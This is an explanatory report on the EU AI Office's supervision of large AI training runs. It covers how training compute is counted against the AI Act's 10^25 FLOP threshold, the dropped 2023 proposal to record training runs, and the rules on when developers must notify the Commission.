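# The EU AI Office, large AI training runs, and computing power outside the Union

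## What are a training run, a compute provider and the AI Office?

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its powers come from the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act's strictest duties fall on developers whose models took an exceptional amount of computation to make, with the threshold set at 10^25 arithmetic operations. That computation takes place in training runs, continuous computing jobs in which a large cluster of machines sets a model's parameters from data. Most clusters of that size are outside the Union, as are most of the companies that own or rent them.

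### What happens in a training run

A model consists of a very large number of numerical values, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. At the start of training the values are arbitrary, and a language model produces gibberish. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, batch by batch, through an enormous body of text. Afterwards the developer usually refines the model on smaller sets of examples and on human ratings of its answers, then deploys it for customers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call training the most computationally intensive part of developing a model.

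All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions of numbers with a decimal point. Each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the measure of speed that chip makers advertise. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor from 2020, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying the operations per chip by the number of chips gives the training compute of the whole run.

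The same arithmetic shows why developers need so many chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A single A100 would need more than 2,000 years to do that much computation. OpenAI probably used about 25,000 of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At their rated speed, they would finish in a little over four weeks. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If they reach 40 per cent of their rated speed, the run takes about eleven weeks.

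The chips in a training run have to exchange results at every step, because each correction to the parameters starts from the values left by the previous one. Operators therefore pack the chips close together. One standard Nvidia rack, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 processors and needs liquid cooling. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Developers have also made their runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training time accounts for about a third of the growth in the scale of runs since 2018.

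### How large the known runs are

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because companies spent more and partly because chips improved. The table compares some of Epoch AI's estimates with the Act's threshold.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.03 |
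| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | about 50 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger runs may have gone unreported, since developers of the leading models now rarely publish the figures an outsider would need to calculate training compute. Commentators who reason from the number of chips a company had available put the largest models of 2026 at around 10^27 FLOP, but no developer has confirmed such a figure. Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

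These estimates should be read with some caution, especially near the Act's threshold. The calculation is fairly direct when a developer discloses either the number of parameters and the amount of data, or the chips and the duration. When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose training compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, had 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that the researchers thought were below it but could not rule out.

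An estimate of this sort also covers only the final run, and the many smaller experiments a developer carries out beforehand can cost more than the run itself. A newer and better model does not always come from a larger run. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its development as a whole probably took more compute, since OpenAI's spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected total of about $9 billion in 2025.

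### Why regulators look at computing power

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. Researchers describe this pattern with "scaling laws", which relate computation to a model's prediction error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that the link between training compute and capability has weakened because developers now also gain capability from computation when a model is used and from data that other models generate, and because better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute.

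A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, because by then it has to settle the size of the model and the quantity of data, and reserve the chips. Tests of what a model can do could in principle give a regulator a better proxy for danger, but they can only be run on a finished model. Heim and Koessler base much of their argument on this difference in timing. They recommend a compute threshold as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and would use evaluations of those models to choose safety measures.

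Cost also limits who can carry out very large training runs. Nvidia's H100 chip sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. At that price, the chips alone would cost about $3.4 billion. A rule that applies only to very large runs therefore has almost no effect on universities and small companies.

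Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, but a hundred thousand chips need a building, a power supply and cooling. At roughly 1,000 watts per chip, they draw 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the power consumption of the largest sites to that of small cities. The cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. This detectability is the first property Sastry and colleagues list as making computing power governable. They add that owners can deny people access to hardware, that computation is easy to count, and that a handful of companies control the supply of chips.

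Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could complete more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A run just above the Act's threshold no longer fills a large data centre. Although the building is visible from above, nobody can distinguish such a run from the routine work of answering chatbot queries. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers often do not know for sure who is using the machines inside a finished site.

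### The developer, the compute provider, and the firm that is both

In an invented example, a company in California designs a language model. It has no data centre, so it rents tens of thousands of chips for three months from a cloud firm with a site in Texas. It trains the model there and then sells access to businesses in Paris over the internet.

The Californian company is the developer, which trains the model and offers it to customers. The AI Act calls such a company the model's "provider" and makes it responsible for the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The cloud firm is a compute provider, meaning a company that owns or operates the data centres and chips on which models are trained, for itself or for customers. The cloud firm does not decide what the model can do, and it may never learn what its customer was computing.

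The developer has the architecture, the dataset and a running count of the operations, while the compute provider has the contract, the number of chips, the rental period and the electricity bill. From the number of chips, their rated speed and the length of the rental, the provider could calculate an upper limit on the size of the run without seeing the customer's code. Heim and Koessler list this possibility of outside confirmation among the advantages of training compute as a measure. In the Texas case, the provider could check the developer's figure if a regulator had the right to ask.

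Some firms both train models and provide computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and installs them in its own data centres. It rents computing power to outside customers through its cloud business and also supplies its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. When Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's machines, the same corporate group holds both the operation count and the electricity bill, so there is no independent witness as there is in the Texas case.

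The owners and users of computing power differ enough that Epoch AI counts them separately. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added a dataset of users to its dataset of owners. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest served other purposes and other customers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers use many of the large machines remotely through cloud services. A French developer can rent computing power in Texas as easily as a Californian one can, so a machine's location does not show who is behind a training run.

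### The AI Office and the dates of the Act

The AI Office is a service within the European Commission, in the department responsible for digital policy, rather than an independent agency. Unlike the European Medicines Agency, it has no legal personality or management board of its own. Its staff do the daily work of supervision, but a formal demand for documents or a fine is legally an act of the Commission, whose members also conduct the Union's trade policy towards the United States. The Office can get technical advice from other parts of the Commission. From September 2024 to June 2025, it worked with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, to run a pool of 15 outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The study by Erben and colleagues came out of that work.

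The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For the largest models, these duties include notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and intrusion. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including through fines, a year later, on 2 August 2026, so it has had this power for only a few weeks.

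In the Texas case, the Office's most obvious link to the training run is the sale in Paris. The chips, the logs and the electricity meter are in Texas, under American law, and the people who planned the run are in California. Even Erben and colleagues, the experts who advised the Commission, write that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal discussions with employees of AI companies. What can an office in Brussels find out about a training run on another continent, and what can it do about it?

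## Does the AI Act tell the AI Office to record and monitor large training runs?

The AI Act does not tell the AI Office to record and monitor large training runs. The European Parliament proposed this task in June 2023, in its negotiating position on the Act, but the adopted law does not include it or the phrase "large training runs". Developers have to report certain models to the Commission, but nobody has to keep a record of training runs.

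The proposal did not become law, though its late publication makes that easy to miss. The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, but the Union's Official Journal did not publish them until 23 January 2024, as document C/2024/506. By then negotiators had already agreed on a different text, which the European Parliament (2024) approved in March and which formally replaced the June amendments.

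The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each settle their own version, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the trilogue ended in agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament's text of June 2023 was its starting position in those negotiations.

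### The wording of 2023

The task appears almost in its final form in the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, a parliamentary draft of April 2023. The draft defines large training runs as the production of powerful AI models that require "computing resources above a very high threshold". It gives no figure for the threshold, which the AI Office was to set in guidelines and revise from time to time.

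Parliament kept both the definition, as Amendment 170, and the task, as part of Amendment 529, with one change to the task. Under the April draft, the Office was to decide when "training an AI model" counts as a large run. In the June text, Parliament changed that phrase to "training a foundation model". "Foundation model" was its term for roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. A very large run for a narrow purpose, such as weather forecasting, could have counted in April but not in June. The unchanged definition still covered any "powerful AI model", so it did not quite match the task.

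Under the June wording, letter (r) of a proposed Article 56b, the Office would have issued guidelines on what counts as a large training run. It would also have had to "record and monitor known instances of large training runs" and publish an annual report on the development, spread and use of foundation models, with policy options. Under neighbouring provisions, the Office would have had to monitor foundation models and hold a regular dialogue with their developers, which national authorities could have attended.

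The recording task seems to have attracted little attention. It was one of 19 on the Office's list, in a package that Parliament adopted by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The official summary of the vote, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, mentions five of the Office's tasks but not this one.

### What the Office could have known

Parliament proposed a different kind of AI Office from the one that exists today. The Commission's original proposal provided for a European Artificial Intelligence Board, a committee of national authorities chaired by the Commission. Parliament proposed replacing the Board with an independent body that had its own legal personality and an executive director who could take no instructions from any government. Each member state's supervisory authority would have had one vote on the management board, where the Commission would have had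 a seat but no vote.

This independent body would have had little power over companies. National supervisory authorities would have imposed the fines, while the Office would have advised them, coordinated their joint investigations and mediated their disputes. Its list of tasks gave it no right to demand documents from a developer or inspect a data centre.

Under the draft, the Office would have recorded only "known" training runs. The task came with no power to find others, and the draft did not require developers to announce a run when they started one.

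The Office's best source of information would probably have been registration. Under the April draft, developers had to register each foundation model in an EU database before offering it in the Union, and describe the computing power and training time it had required. The entry would have arrived when the model was ready for sale, possibly months after the training run. A developer that kept its model for internal use or sold it only outside the Union would not have made an entry. Parliament's June text also exempted research, testing and development from the law until a system came onto the market. This exemption fits poorly with a task of recording training runs, which take place entirely during development.

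The draft put no reporting duty on compute providers. The April version included "know your business customer" checks, a name borrowed from anti-money-laundering rules, but the developer had to carry them out. It had to obtain a business's name, address and proof of identity before the business could build a product on its model. A cloud firm that rented out 25,000 chips for three months did not have to ask what the customer wanted them for. In the hypothetical case of the Californian company and the data centre in Texas, the Office would have learned of the run from the company's registration or from press reports.

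A record compiled this way might have resembled the list of models that Epoch AI keeps from public sources. It would have had official standing and better figures for models on sale in the Union, but it would have been no better at revealing runs that a developer wanted to keep secret.

### From runs to models

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a draft from the last days of the trilogue in December 2023, contains neither the definition of large training runs nor the task of recording them. Instead, it introduces a presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission publishes a list of these models and keeps it up to date. The adopted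 Act includes all of these provisions.

The change added a numerical threshold, which Parliament's text had lacked. It also made the law regulate the model rather than the training run. The amount of computation still counts, but as evidence of what the model can probably do. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training has finished, but the notification concerns the model that will result. Parliament's text would have required a record of the run itself, whatever became of the model.

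If the Commission "becomes aware" of a model with systemic risk that the developer has not notified, it can designate the model on its own initiative. This keeps a weakness of the June text because, like Parliament's "known instances", it depends on the information reaching Brussels. With that information, Parliament's Office could have added the run to its record, whereas the Commission can now impose the Act's duties on the developer and demand documents.

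### What is documented about the reasons

*Lineage Entries*, a collection of short histories of legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, describes a disagreement among the three institutions. Parliament wanted public disclosures about every foundation model, regardless of risk. The Council preferred to let companies regulate themselves through a code of conduct, because it feared binding rules would hold back young European firms. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final Act follows that approach.

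The French, German and Italian governments were most closely associated with the Council's preference. In November 2023 they jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models as such and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. The December draft partly met their demands. It provides for codes of practice that developers can use to demonstrate compliance, but the underlying duties are binding.

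This dispute explains why the Act has tiers, but not what happened to the recording task, which Lenhart and colleagues do not mention. In an introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Nathalie Smuha attributes the difficulty of the negotiations to disagreements on many points, from the law's scope to its enforcement. A notification duty covers some of what the record would have covered, which may have made the task look dispensable. It remains unclear whether anybody argued for keeping the task, or whether it simply disappeared when the negotiators rewrote the provisions around it.

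### The proposed task and the adopted law

The table sets each part of Parliament's proposal beside its nearest equivalent in the law as adopted in 2024.

| Parliament's text of June 2023 | Nearest equivalent in the adopted law | What has no successor |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on what counts as a large training run, with periodic updates | Article 51 sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission can amend | A threshold that the Office itself sets through guidelines |
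| A record of known large training runs | Article 52(6) requires a public list of models with systemic risk | A record of runs, including those that lead to no listed model |
| Monitoring of large training runs | Articles 88 to 92 provide for supervision of developers, expert alerts, requests for information and model evaluations; Article 56 provides for monitoring of codes of practice | A task of following the runs themselves |
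| An annual report on foundation models, with policy options | Article 112 requires periodic evaluations of the Act and of the AI Office | A yearly public account of how the models are developing and spreading |
| An independent Office with legal personality | Article 64 and a Commission Decision of January 2024 place the Office inside the Commission | Independence from the Commission |

The Act preserves the threshold better than any other part of the proposal, though by a different legal route. To change the figure of 10^25, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The Office that Parliament proposed could have changed the threshold by rewriting its own guidelines.

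The current system already uses guidelines for a lower threshold. The Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 treat a much smaller figure, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Lenhart and colleagues say the Commission can revise such guidance far more easily than a law, although they still expect it to lag behind the leading developers. They also report the objection that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to design their models to stay just below it. The same objection would have applied to a threshold in guidelines, but the Office could have responded faster. However, a figure in the Act itself gives developers more certainty about when the strictest duties apply and gives the Commission a stronger legal basis for fining them.

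The public has lost more information about training runs than the AI Office has. Article 52(6) does not require the published list to state how much computation a model took, or when and where the developer trained it. Developers must keep the number of operations and the training time in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The April 2023 draft would have put comparable information in an EU database. Without one, outsiders still depend on estimates.

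The AI Office now has the legal power to monitor whether developers comply with the AI Act and whether those who signed a code of practice keep to it. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a model that may present systemic risk. With these powers, the Office can ask a developer about a particular training run. But the Act does not tell the Office to monitor training runs in general, and no provision requires anyone to count how many runs above 10^25 FLOP are under way in a given month.

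Parliament's proposed annual report has the weakest counterpart in the final Act. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and competences, and to report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. These reviews cover the law and its institutions. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates, the largest runs would become almost 400 times larger between one four-yearly review and the next, so an annual report would have tracked the technology more closely.

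### Who decides the Office's tasks now

Parliament would have listed 19 tasks for the Office in the law itself. The adopted provision on the Office, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 64* page, has only two sentences. The Commission is to develop the Union's expertise in AI through the Office, and member states are to make the Office's work easier. Other articles give the Office specific jobs, such as helping to draw up codes of practice. The Act's definitions, printed beside the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* page, describe the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treat every reference to it as a reference to the Commission.

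The decision by which the European Commission (2024) set up the AI Office in January 2024, before Parliament had voted on the final Act, describes the Office's work more fully. A footnote specifies that the Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the Union's financial rules, a category for administrative units that perform specific tasks across the institutions. One of the tasks listed in the decision is to "monitor the evolution of AI markets and technologies". This is the closest that the Office's current mandate comes to Parliament's idea of general monitoring of the field. The task is broad enough to include large training runs, but the decision does not mention them.

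The Commission can amend the decision without a vote in Parliament because the decision is its own. It could therefore instruct its staff to keep a register of large training runs, using notifications, technical documentation and public sources. It would need legislation to require developers to announce runs or compute providers to report customers.

The Union's legislators could have added these duties this year, when they amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals, the explanatory part at the head of the regulation, describe a larger role for the AI Office in supervising AI systems, the finished products built on models. The Office becomes responsible for systems developed within the same corporate group as their underlying model, with some exceptions, and for systems that are part of very large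 online platforms or search engines. The recitals restate that the Commission alone has authority over general-purpose models. They also call for adequate staff and money for the Office, as Parliament's text had done in 2023. None of the new responsibilities they describe for the Office concerns training runs.

Parliament wanted an independent body, and that idea may come up again before the recording of training runs does. In its August 2029 report, the Commission must assess how enforcement is organised and whether the Union needs a separate agency for it.

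## How is a run measured, and when must the Commission be told?

A developer's duty to notify the Commission of a model depends mainly on whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Article 51(2). Above that threshold, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

A developer that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model can try to show that the model is an exception. Using less doesn't guarantee an exemption, because the model may still turn out to be as capable as the leading ones, or the Commission may designate it.

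The Act sets a compute threshold but says very little about how to measure a training run against it. The instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Guidelines do not bind developers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts differently can expect the Commission to dispute its method.

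### Two ways of counting

One method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and the share of that speed they actually reach (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose the Californian company in the earlier example rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second, or 6.8 × 10^23 per day. Over 90 days this comes to about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the Act's threshold of 10^25, which the run passes on its fifteenth day.

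The other method starts from the model. For the most common type of large language model, the developer multiplies the number of parameters (P) by the number of tokens in the training data (D), tokens being the words and word fragments into which the software divides text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. If the Californian company's model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 25.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

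The two results agree to within one per cent because the example's figures are consistent with each other. In a real run the results could easily differ by more, because utilisation varies from day to day and a developer planning a run has to guess it. At 50 per cent utilisation, which the European Commission assumes in its sample calculations, the same chips would perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

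A chip's peak speed also depends on how precisely it stores numbers. The figure of 989 trillion applies to 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. The Guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the 16-bit speed in the formula could therefore report only about half of the true total.

The formula based on model size has weaknesses too. It leaves out the computation that relates each token to the tokens before it, which is small for short passages but grows with their length. It also counts every parameter as used for every token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so entering the full number would overstate the result. In such cases the developer has to return to the general method of counting the passes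 through the model and multiplying by the operations in each.

A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One model in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

### What belongs in the total

The Act refers to "cumulative" computation. The examples in Recital 111 are pre-training (the long first run on a large body of text), the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model has produced) and fine-tuning. The European Commission derives from this a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table shows how the rule applies to the main kinds of work.

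| Computation | In the total? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Everything that directly contributes to changing the parameters |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Same rule as for pre-training |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes discarded data: if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count |
| Training behind parameters taken from other models | Yes | Applies when a developer merges models or starts from an existing one |
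| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Developers may be unable to tell it from other public data |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | Only if they do not improve the model |
| Exploratory and failed experiments | No | They help only through what the researchers learn |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one | No | Known as distillation |
| Training auxiliary models | No | For example, a model that scores another model's answers |
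| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | The chips do this work, so a count taken from hardware has to leave it out |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the software reinforces the attempts that score well. Recital 111 does not mention this method, but the general rule covers it because it changes the parameters and improves the model. The model generates the attempts for its own training, so they appear to count in the same way as non-public synthetic data. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP, not including the compute used to train on them. A developer that applied the formula 6 × P × D to the pre-training data alone would leave out all of this compute.

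Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer could spend 6 × 10^25 FLOP training a large model, keep it inside the company, and use its answers to train a smaller one. The smaller model's total would include the compute used to generate those answers, provided they were not public, but not the 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A model that owes much of its ability to a very large run could then reach customers with a declared total below the threshold. Whether the large model itself comes under the Act depends on whether its developer places it on the market.

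Excluding experiments matters less for measuring a particular model, but it leaves out research that can take more computation than the final run.

A developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a run into stages. Under the Guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and all later work by the same developer belongs to the same model, even after release. A developer that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 of training should notify the Commission. Including training after release is a somewhat broad reading of Recital 111, which refers to methods that improve a model "prior to deployment", and a developer could challenge that reading in court.

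### How accurate the figure has to be

The European Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The developer should document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If the Californian company reports 6.2 × 10^25, the true value should be between about 4.3 × 10^25 and 8.1 × 10^25, a range entirely above the threshold.

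Close to the threshold, whether the developer has to report can depend on the margin. If it estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have no immediate duty to notify, even though the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. It should, however, keep checking its actual and expected usage. The margin is still much smaller than the typical error in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores.

### When another company modifies the model

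Companies often train somebody else's model further for their own purposes. The European Commission wants to spare most of them the duties of a developer. Under its indicative criterion, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For the 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP model, this would be about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, itself a very large training run. The Commission admits that few modifications may reach this level at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

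A company that passes the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, and the modified model also counts as a model with systemic risk. The company needs to document only its own changes.

A company that doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it uses a different figure. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the figure is one third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23 FLOP. In the example, knowing the original training compute lets a company use six times as much compute on a modification before it takes on any duties. Developers who keep their training compute secret therefore make compliance harder for their customers.

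The one-third criterion also seems to leave a small gap just below 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another takes it over and adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the second company has added less than a third of the first company's compute, and the first did not do the additional training. Under the criterion alone, neither would have to notify the Commission. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough. It could also designate the model.

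### When the two weeks begin

Article 52(1) requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted words matter in practice because they can start the two-week period before the model meets the threshold.

If the period began only when the total passed 10^25, the Californian company could train until day 15 and then wait another two weeks. It would notify the Commission around day 29, when the run was almost a third complete. With 100,000 of the same chips, a run would pass the threshold in about three days. A developer could then start and finish a run slightly above 10^25, and begin testing the model, before it had to notify the Commission.

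Developers arrange computing power in advance, for example by renting 20,000 chips for three months. Recital 112 notes that they can therefore know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The European Commission goes a little further and expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they have two weeks from then to notify the Commission.

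A company that finishes its estimate the day before training begins can wait until about day 13 or 14 to notify the Commission. By then it is about a day away from the threshold and has completed roughly 15 per cent of the planned run. The Commission will therefore normally hear of a 90-day run while it is in progress, and possibly before it starts. A run just above 10^25 on a very large cluster can finish in less than two weeks, so the notification could arrive after training has ended.

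In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify earlier, when they commit the resources for pre-training. A company usually has to reserve a large cluster well before using it, so in most cases the notification would come before training starts. They also ask for a clearer definition of how certain a developer must be that it will pass the threshold. The Guidelines address this only in general terms: a notification may be due once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the requirement.

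There is a decent argument against tying the duty to notify to the reservation of computing power. Developers change their plans, and a cluster reserved for one large run may end up carrying out several small ones. The Commission would therefore receive some notifications about models that are never built. But a reservation leaves a dated contract, while it is hard to establish afterwards when a company "knew" something. The contract would be much better evidence for an authority trying to prove that a notification was late.

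### What the notification contains

The developer has to supply the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. According to the European Commission, this covers the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The Californian company would report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and explain its figures for chips, time and utilisation.

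The list does not include the location of the machines, the compute provider, or the start and end dates of training. A developer that uses the hardware method will disclose the number of chips and the duration when it explains its calculation, but one that uses the model's size need not mention either. In the Texas case, the Commission could receive a complete notification and still not know that the run was in Texas.

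Developers submit the document through EU SEND, a platform for confidential exchanges with the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. They also use EU SEND to report serious incidents and to request reassessment of a designation.

### Contesting the classification

With its notification, a developer may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but it has to prove this itself. The obvious argument is that the model will not be as capable as the leading ones, despite the amount of computation. Because the notification may come before the model exists, the developer can rely on forecasts of the model's test scores. The European Commission also strongly advises including details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques.

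The Commission will then ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and how it compares with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better case each year, as the leading models advance. Safety measures don't help at this stage, because the Commission considers them part of the developer's risk management and takes the view that a dangerous model with good safeguards still presents systemic risks.

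Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft of the decision and give it access to the file. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that the decision was based on incomplete or misleading information.

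### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also classify a model without a notification, for example when a developer should have notified but didn't. In that case, it can fine the developer, and the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, even if the developer has done nothing wrong, when it concludes from the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of users, the tools to which the model has access, and its reach in the market. The Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. In this situation, the duties begin when the developer learns of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission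 to reassess the designation, but only if it gives new and detailed reasons.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*. The panel is more likely to detect a capable model than a large training run, because its experts can test a model that is on sale but have no way to examine a run inside a company.

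### Documentation and the Code of Practice

The AI Office can request technical documentation with more details about the run. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to cover the number of operations, the training time and process, the data, the known or estimated energy consumption, and the model's architecture and number of parameters. For models with systemic risk, the developer must also describe its evaluations and adversarial tests.

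An engineer at the AI Office could check whether a declared total is plausible by using the training time, energy consumption and type of chip to estimate how many chips the developer used, then comparing the result with the reported FLOP. Annex XI does not require the name of the compute provider or the location of the data centre, so the Office would have to ask for these separately if it wanted to confirm the figures with somebody else.

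The documentation exemption for open-source models does not apply above the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with systemic risk must comply with all the duties, even if anyone can download the model for free.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance, adds two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The Model Report applies this to a particular model, and signatories commit to preparing it before they place the model on the market. Companies that haven't signed the Code are to report how they intend to comply by other means.

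The Californian company, a signatory, would submit a short notification around the start of training and a much longer report about three months later or more, shortly before the sale in Paris. In between, the AI Office would know that a model of a certain size was coming and could hold technical dialogues with the company about compliance. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes such dialogues as the Office's main working method since 2025.

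### What is publicly known

As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk under Article 52(6), from which it may withhold trade secrets. It has had the legal power to accept or reject developers' arguments and to designate models since 2 August 2025, so a lack of power does not explain the delay.

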